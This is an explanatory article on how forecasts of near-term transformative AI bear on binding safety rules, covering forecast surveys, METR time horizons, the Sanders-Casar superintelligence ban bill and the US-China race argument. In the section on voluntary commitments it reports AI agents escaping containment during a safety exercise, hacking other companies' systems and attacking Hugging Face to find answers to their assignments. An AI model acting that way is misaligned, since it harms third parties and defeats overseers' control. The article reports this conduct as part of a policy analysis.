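# AI Timelines and Binding Safety Rules: How Forecasts of Imminent Transformative AI Affect the Case for Regulation

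## What a forecast horizon is and what makes a safety rule binding

An AI timeline, or forecast horizon, is the time someone expects to pass before AI reaches a stated level of capability. A safety rule is binding if it is a legal requirement that penalizes those who do not comply or gives an authority the power to block them. People who expect powerful AI equally soon, perhaps within a few years, disagree about whether that prospect should make governments readier to impose binding safety rules on the companies that build it. Some think it should, while others fear that such rules would make their country lose its lead or lock in the wrong precautions.

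Much of the disagreement about when "powerful AI" will arrive comes from the vagueness of the term. Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or outperforms people at most mental work, though almost every survey uses a different definition. The rules under debate apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

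### Why a single year misleads

People tend to quote a timeline as a single calendar year, which is normally the median of a forecast that spreads probability over many years. The forecaster thinks transformative AI is as likely to arrive before that year as it is to arrive later or never. Readers can infer little from the median about how the probability is distributed over the earlier years.

Suppose two forecasters both give 2040 as their median date for transformative AI. One thinks that AI will either speed up its own development soon or stall for a long time, and puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 at 25%. The other expects steady progress and puts it at 2%. Their estimates differ more than tenfold for the next three years, which are the years that matter to a legislator deciding whether a law can wait for the next parliament. The first forecaster can consistently favour urgent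 rules despite the 2040 median, since in other fields most governments would not ignore a one-in-four chance of a very large change.

Few published forecasts show the whole spread, but some show enough of it to be useful. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, looked back on a forecast from that January about how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, counting in hours of skilled human work. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. So even over twelve months, on a narrow and well-measured quantity, an experienced forecaster left a two-in-five chance of landing outside a range whose top was nearly three times its bottom. (By March Cotra already thought the forecast too cautious.)

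### How the milestone changes the date

The Forecasting Research Institute keeps a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, and industry and policy figures, and surveys it alongside superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports their answers from April and May. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

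The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

That "if" is easy to miss. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the unconditional median from 2050 to later in the 2050s. These figures are approximate because they multiply one group median by another. The demanding definition also pushes the date back. A single occupation that AI can't yet do is enough to delay AGI, and so is a high running cost, even if a laboratory already has a system that can do the work. A footnote to the same write-up defines the milestone differently again, as the first year in which a commercial system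 beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The same experts expected much bigger changes when the institute asked about AI's effects instead of its abilities. They placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. On average, they gave a 35% chance to a level comparable to electricity, 24% to one comparable to agriculture, and 11% to the top level, whose example is the rise of humans. In total, they gave a 70% chance that AI will be at least as consequential as electricity by 2040, but about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039. People can therefore cite this panel to support either the view that powerful AI is decades away or the view that it is near.

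METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is best known for measuring their task time horizon. This measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete, and despite its name it is not a forecast. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, using timed attempts where possible, and then has the AI agent try each task several times. It fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. It does not mean that the AI works alone for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person can do in that time. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity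 and have clear success criteria, and the human times are for experts who are new to the job.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that gives tenfold growth in a year. The seven-month doubling time that METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025 would give a little more than threefold growth.

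Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A doubling also may not represent the same gain in ability at every task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

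To turn such a measurement into a forecast, a forecaster has to choose a task length that matters and assume that the trend lasts. If task length doubles every 3.6 months from the November figures, it reaches a working month (about 167 hours) in late summer 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in autumn 2028. With the older seven-month doubling, it reaches a working year in mid-2030. None of these dates is a forecast for AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because the method does not cover the work of nursing managers, judges or sales staff.

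It may not even cover ordinary work in AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on AI use inside their own organisations. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 33-fold gap amounts to about 18 months of delay, provided that performance on real work improves as fast as performance on tests. Naam argues that it does not, and that the gap is widening. The forecast date depends far more on these relative rates of improvement than on the size of the gap today.

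The shortest horizons are for a narrower milestone, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew on a METR assessment of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which found capabilities there advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. This need not contradict a median of 2050, because a forecaster could expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and still expect decades to pass before a cheap commercial product outperforms nearly every professional in every office occupation. Many who expect the first milestone that soon, however, think the second would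 follow quickly.

Expectations also differ between people who build AI and everyone else. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put similar questions to US adults and Anthropic staff. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be capable of at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The two groups differed mostly in how fast they expected AI to advance. According to a Korean summary on the forum PyTorchKR (2026), the survey polled 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026, and both groups judged AI's current abilities in much the same way. They also drew a similar link between AI doing more of their own job and higher unemployment.

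These percentages are shares of people, so 39% is not the public's probability of a Nobel-level discovery. The staff figure is also hard to interpret. Employees of a frontier company may see unreleased models and know things that outsiders do not, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take such a job, and their pay may depend on others believing that progress will be rapid.

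### From promises to prohibitions

Rules differ a good deal in what they require of a company and in what happens if it refuses, though people often argue about regulation as if it were either on or off. Rules range from light to heavy roughly as follows.

| Kind of rule | What it asks of a company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | To keep a promise, with no legal penalty for leaving | Seven AI companies' promises to the White House in July 2023, among them to test models before release |
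| Disclosure duty | To publish or report stated facts | California's frontier AI transparency law of 2025, under which large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| Mandatory testing | To look for dangers in a set way and reduce those it finds | The EU AI Act's requirement of adversarial testing for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Licensing | To obtain permission before selling or releasing a product | US medicines law, under which the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before sale |
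| Prohibition | Not to build or use a thing at all | The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified ill-treatment |

Everything below the first row of the table is binding, because refusing to comply has legal consequences. California can seek up to a million dollars for a violation. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for those enforcement powers. The US executive order of June 2026 belongs in the first row, at least on paper, because it invites companies to show the government their top models before release.

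The people who write heavier rules need to know more. A legislature can order companies to report serious incidents without knowing what the incidents will be, and the reports then supply evidence for later laws. Mandatory testing requires tests that detect the danger in question. A licensing authority has to decide, before a product is in use, what counts as safe enough. To prohibit something, lawmakers must define it in terms that engineers can recognise and courts can apply, which is hard for a capability that nobody has yet built. Rules further down the table therefore depend on more evidence, and a short forecast horizon leaves little time to gather it.

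### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts working with nominees from over 30 countries, calls this problem the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early risks "entrenching ineffective interventions", while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report does not say which error is worse and, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy noted, makes no specific policy recommendations.

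The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the danger of waiting more sharply, warning that if capabilities leap suddenly, delay could make mitigation impossible. It also offered a partial solution in early-warning systems that trigger particular precautions when new evidence of risk appears. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that the state's governor had convened, quoted this dilemma, and California passed its transparency law a few months later. A disclosure duty is a natural choice for a legislature facing the dilemma, since it imposes a fairly small burden if the danger proves remote and yields information if it does not.

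David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but cannot foresee which changes will be needed. By the time the harm is clear, industries, habits and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which concluded that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A law against dust would have been feasible, but it would have addressed almost none of what later mattered about cars.

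Collingridge did not think better prediction would solve this. He advised assuming that decisions made in ignorance will often be wrong, and so preferring those that are easy to correct once the error shows. This approach works well when errors show gradually and leave time for repair, as they did with cars over several decades, but badly if the first clear evidence is a catastrophe or if the technology changes faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

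A short forecast horizon makes waiting more dangerous, because the period in which a rule could still help may close before good evidence arrives. It also makes acting more error-prone, because lawmakers must write the rule while they know least about the systems it will govern. A long horizon eases both problems. A shorter forecast therefore does not straightforwardly strengthen the case for regulation, since it makes both mistakes more serious without settling which one a government should fear more.

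Some people who think transformative AI may arrive soon want governments to pass binding rules now, because little time may remain to pass any. Others who share that forecast think speed matters more, either to stay ahead of rival states or to get defences working in time, and that binding rules would cause delays that could not be made up. Those who doubt the near-term forecasts would either wait for firmer evidence of new dangers or use the law to address harms that AI already causes. Advocates of staged rules want legislatures to agree in advance on requirements that take effect only when a stated capability or risk appears, so that the law does not depend on predicting when that will happen.

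## The case for binding rules now because little time may remain

People who want binding rules soon usually make four claims. AI that people can't control may arrive within a few years, and the harm it does might be impossible to undo. Competing companies will not hold back voluntarily. Since laws take years to write and enforce, legislators have to start before anyone can prove the danger. The claims about timing and slow lawmaking depend on a short forecast, while the other two would be just as true if the technology were decades away.

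### From a near date to a law

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, forecasts superintelligence by 2030, which is one of the shorter forecasts. Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Patel expects it by 2030 even though he does not think today's models are close to replacing office workers. He has argued for a year and a half that they lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful.

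Campaigners often cite companies' intentions instead of making their own forecasts. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), an open letter calling for a prohibition, says that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". An ambition is weaker evidence than a forecast, because companies often miss their targets. But legislators do not need to be sure that an attempt will succeed when deciding whether to regulate it.

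The argument from irreversibility is older than AI. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a planner who expects to learn more later should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step than average costs and benefits alone would suggest. Their example was building on wild land, where a developer who waits can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness after it is developed. Similarly, a government that bans superintelligence unnecessarily loses some years of benefits but can later lift the ban, while one that wrongly allows it may lose the ability to make any further decisions.

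This argument does not require catastrophe to be likely, and its supporters disagree about the odds. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted two AI company employees who back a ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cerón Uribe's view is enough for the precautionary argument and is much easier to defend than Scholz's.

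The argument holds only if the probability of disaster is more than negligible, since otherwise it would forbid almost any new technology. It also requires that people learn something useful during the delay. If nobody works out how to control such systems while a ban is in force, the government faces the same choice later. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance to patients who die before AI helps find a cure. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments endorsed precaution against irreversible environmental damage but limited it to "cost-effective measures", so the size of the losses from delay matters.

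The evidence that voluntary restraint fails comes largely from AI companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites three. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay releases if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in 2025. The senator's office argued that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, even though all three had acknowledged that their models had hacked into other companies' systems. In the best-known case, described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

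Not all of these incidents were escapes in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

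It is also hard to show that a company has broken this kind of promise. The company itself decides whether its safeguards are adequate, so it can carry on and say that the condition for pausing was never met. That supports the case for binding rules at least as well as a plain breach would. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, objected to commitments that rest on the industry's own tolerance for risk. This "is not how this works in any other industry", Casar said, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A company that pauses alone also loses customers and staff to rivals who build the system anyway. This may be part of the reason why the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight, since a rule that binds every company costs each of them less than pausing alone.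 (Large companies can also gain from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.)

The last step in the argument is that lawmaking is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. If Congress took up a US bill in January 2027 and it moved at the same pace, it would take effect in 2032, two years after Patel's date. Lighter laws can take effect much faster, as California's transparency law did, but they require much less of companies. Anyone who accepts a forecast like Patel's and wants rules stronger than disclosure requirements therefore has to start well before the evidence is conclusive, or find a way to restrict development while the rules are being written.

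### What the advocates ask for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. By the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of the left and right. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools, which the institute thinks could do a great deal of good.

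The institute's earlier open letter, in March 2023, had called only for a six-month pause in training the largest models. A signatory of the new statement, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this time the demand was for a ban. The signatories set no date for lifting it and did not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists. That omission matters because the field's leading scientists disagree in public.

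In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. They want international monitoring of all large collections of AI chips, and suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without it. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods, and they think governments must be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by force as a last resort.

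Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025) have drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while preserving access to current, safe applications. Much of the plan concerns verification because the two countries do not trust each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The idea predates the rapid progress of 2026. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft global moratorium that drew on principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

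Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar have put the demand into a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. The bill contains a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a list of forbidden traits.

The scope of the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which seems to have changed during September. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. That would include AGI as most people use the term. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the later text covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also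 cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general ability.

The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. OpenAI probably passed that figure with GPT-4 in 2023, so the pause would cover systems well below today's frontier. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The sponsors deal with slow lawmaking by making companies stop until the rules are ready, whereas they can normally build what they like until a rule forbids it. Sanders defended the approach by comparing AI development to racing towards a cliff, where "you hit the brakes".

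The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The United States would have to seek a worldwide ban, partly to address the worry that a domestic pause would help China.

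Casar began to press for a narrower measure in November. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, a day after METR published an assessment attributing most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Rep. Ro Khanna of California had planned a similar bill in September, Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

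### Which demands need a short horizon

Advocates often argue together that superintelligence may arrive soon and that it could do great harm, but the two claims support different demands. One way to separate them is to imagine a legislator who became confident that superintelligence could not arrive before 2046, which is a stronger belief than a median forecast of 2046.

| Demand | When it would end | Does the case survive a 20-year horizon? |
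|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Never in the bill; on scientific consensus and public support in the Statement | Yes, though passing it soon matters less |
| International agreement | When AI development can proceed without the risks, in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Yes, with more time to negotiate |
| Immediate pause on large models | When the new department has staff and rules | Mostly not |
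| Ban on recursive self-improvement | When government has better control or safeguards | Yes, if the definition is narrow |
| Ban on models that help design weapons | No end date | Yes |
| A federal AI agency | No end date | Yes |

The case for banning superintelligence holds even if timelines are long, because the ban's supporters object to superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think its outcome is easy to predict even though its date is not, so a later date would change little beyond their schedule. Campaigners drafted a moratorium treaty in 2023, when METR's task time horizons were only minutes long, which suggests that their support did not depend on rapid progress. Longer timelines do weaken the argument in one way, because twenty years of research might make superintelligence safe to build. That possibility is a reason to prefer the Statement's conditional prohibition to a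 permanent one.

The case for the pause depends much more on timing. If superintelligence were at least twenty years away, the new department could hire its staff and write its rules while companies kept working, and stopping them in the meantime would prevent little. If it might arrive in 2030, setting up the department could take all the time that remains.

Recursive self-improvement is a harder case because it could make a long forecast wrong. Many people who expect superintelligence in the 2040s assume that AI will not soon take over its own development. A ban that applied only if this happened would protect them if their assumption proved wrong, and would place almost no burden on them until then. The case for the ban on weapons design doesn't depend on whether or when superintelligence arrives, since a much less capable model could do that harm.

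Not everyone who expects a longer horizon reaches these answers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that current methods will soon produce AGI, supports an AI agency and asked the Senate for one in 2023. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the permanent, unilateral ban, though he allowed that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, until there are better ideas about regulation and alignment. His reason for a pause is that governments and researchers are unprepared, which can be true at any horizon. Some people who take superintelligence seriously also want less than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", and Anthropic has proposed mandatory testing.

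### Would a ban on precursors catch today's models?

The most damaging objection to the bill is that it would outlaw systems already in use. Reason points out that the first precursor on the bill's list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, a trait also on the list. By the sponsors' own description, companies would have to withdraw the leading models. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer could go to prison for ignoring the risk that a model had a listed trait that no court had yet defined.

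The sponsors could accept the first part of this. They believe companies have already lost control of their most advanced systems, and Casar wants Congress to "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. The list of traits doesn't make clear which useful systems would remain legal. The general test for a precursor is whether it "could lead to" superintelligence, which might describe almost any improvement in a general-purpose model.

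Supporters have a better reply, which is that regulators need to act early. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a law against whatever might cause extinction would be useless, because regulators have to intervene before the harm occurs. In its account, nuclear treaties worked by banning concrete precursors. It also calls for clear thresholds and strict liability, under which a developer is responsible even for harm it didn't intend. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no comparable way to measure whether a model "greatly" accelerates research. The nuclear comparison therefore supports banning precursors but counts against this list of them.

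A limit on computing power is easier to check, which is presumably why the pause uses one. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed limit gradually allows more capable systems.

A skinny bill would not remove the difficulty by itself. When asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, which uses the term once and doesn't define it. Engineers at AI companies already use models to write code and run experiments, and METR's finding suggests that this has sped up their research considerably. A ban on all such help would stop ordinary work. But if the ban covered only systems that design their successors with no human involvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step without really checking it. A workable definition would probably have to specify how much of the research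 people must direct and understand, and enforcing it would require inspectors with access to the company's internal work.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist". But Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, before anyone had cloned a person. Lawmakers there had a clear act to prohibit, which was placing a cloned embryo in a womb. Superintelligence has no such clear boundary yet, so a legislature that wanted to move quickly would have to choose one knowing that it might be wrong.

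### Would emergency rules outlast the emergency?

Critics also worry that a pause passed in a hurry would become permanent, and an earlier proposal from Sanders gives them some reason for concern. In March 2026 he and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a further condition, that the new legislation must expressly end the moratorium. If Congress passed strong safety laws but forgot that clause, or could not agree on it, the moratorium would stay in force.

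The pause in the September bill could last just as long, even if no one decides that it should. It ends when the department is fully staffed and has written its rules, so a president who left posts empty or a lawsuit that blocked the rules could extend it for years. Officials who opposed the bill might therefore prolong the restriction they disliked by leaving the department understaffed.

Those who want a permanent ban on superintelligence do not see its permanence as a flaw, because they do not think the danger will pass. They can also argue that, if the harm is irreversible, ending a restriction too early is a worse mistake than keeping it too long. Neither argument offers much support for the pause, which its sponsors present as temporary.

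The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, but its record is mixed. The US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Still, people who favour a pause because they expect superintelligence by 2030 should be fairly comfortable with one that expires in, say, 2032. If they insist on an open-ended pause, they are probably relying more on the severity of the harm than on their forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

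A successful pause, however, would prevent the forecast event. If nobody had built superintelligence by 2032, supporters would credit the pause, critics would say the danger had never been close, and nobody could tell from the date alone who was right. A legislature deciding on renewal would need other evidence, such as whether researchers had learned to control the strongest existing models. It could order that research when it passed the pause and make renewal depend on the results.

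## The case that little time favours speed over binding rules

Some people who expect powerful AI within a few years oppose a pause for that reason. They think the first country to build it will gain an advantage that no rival can reverse, and that a rule binding only American companies would delay the United States by months. That delay could decide a contest that ends in 2030, though it would hardly matter in one lasting thirty years.

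### From an essay to a government position

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling future superintelligence, published the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the steps. AGI would speed up AI research so much that superintelligence followed about a year later. Superintelligence would accelerate every field of science and technology, including weapons. China was still competitive, and if it reached superintelligence first, it might be able to impose a stable totalitarian regime on the world. Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. Lawfare pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an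 investment fund based on the same thesis.

Aschenbrenner thought controlling superhuman AI would be difficult but probably possible, and he valued a lead partly because the leader could use some of it for safety work. A country two years ahead can stop for six months at the most dangerous stage and stay ahead, which a country two months ahead can't do. But a lead only helps safety if the leader does eventually slow down, and competing companies are unlikely to do that unless someone makes them. His reason for speed now is therefore also a reason to have a binding rule ready for later.

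US officials have often called for speed without sharing his forecast. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that AI was comparable to the steam engine and that too much regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). He said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). His evidence, as quoted by the US government outlet VOA, was mostly about investment. He expected over half of an estimated $700 billion in AI spending in 2028 to go to the United States, and credited the country's "open regulatory environment".

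None of this requires AGI to be near. Steam engines took most of a century to transform industry, and a government certain that AGI was forty years away could have given the same speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for favouring "permissionless innovation", the principle that companies should be free to try new things without asking first. That principle long predates the current forecasts. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, concluded around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 that a rapid take-off was not happening, but he kept opposing heavy regulation.

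President Donald Trump's position is harder to classify. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), and said that critics were raising "things that won't happen". He therefore accepted Aschenbrenner's view of the prize but not of the danger. By November he was more open to safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) has the remarks.)

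He was wrong about China, which since August 2023 has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. These rules mainly concern political content, so they don't replace testing whether a model is dangerous, but they do slow Chinese companies down.

### A binding rule aimed at the rival

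Most people who make the race argument accept one kind of binding rule, export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. The controls are meant to slow the buyers, but they legally bind sellers such as Nvidia, and a wilful violation can mean up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders-Casar bill. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised both to remove regulations on American AI developers and to enforce the chip controls more strictly.

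China does have far less computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The export controls are not the only reason, because American companies also spend far more. Some chips also get past the controls. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, described trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies have also adapted to the shortage by building dozens of open models on what DW calls "good enough" technology.

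Export controls make the most sense if AGI is near. They give China a strong reason to develop its own chips, which it will probably manage eventually. If the contest ends in 2030, the controls only need to keep China short of chips until then. If AGI arrives in 2050, their main result may be a Chinese chip industry that the United States can no longer hold back. Nvidia has argued for years that the controls help its Chinese competitors. In December 2025 Trump said the company could sell its H200 chip in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. That makes some sense as trade policy, but it would be a strange deal for someone who expected the next few years to decide the world's balance of power.

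### How large the American lead is

Regulation could end the United States' lead in AI if that lead is small, and most estimates find that the country is ahead, but not by years. Two of the sources measure overall ability: Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from the US government's testing centre, CAISI. Two others cover only the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. These are *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Both compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this gap is similar to the national one but not identical.

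| Models compared with the frontier | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, overall ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | April 2026 | About 8 months | NIST |
| Open-weight models, overall ability | Early 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber ability | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | UK AISI |
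| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber ability | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Best open-weight model, cyber ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |

A single release can make America's AI lead seem to vanish. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, on a leaderboard where users vote for the answers they prefer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an assumed lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Six days later, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.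 A military advantage depends more on abilities like those in the government test than on the pleasant and useful answers that users vote for.

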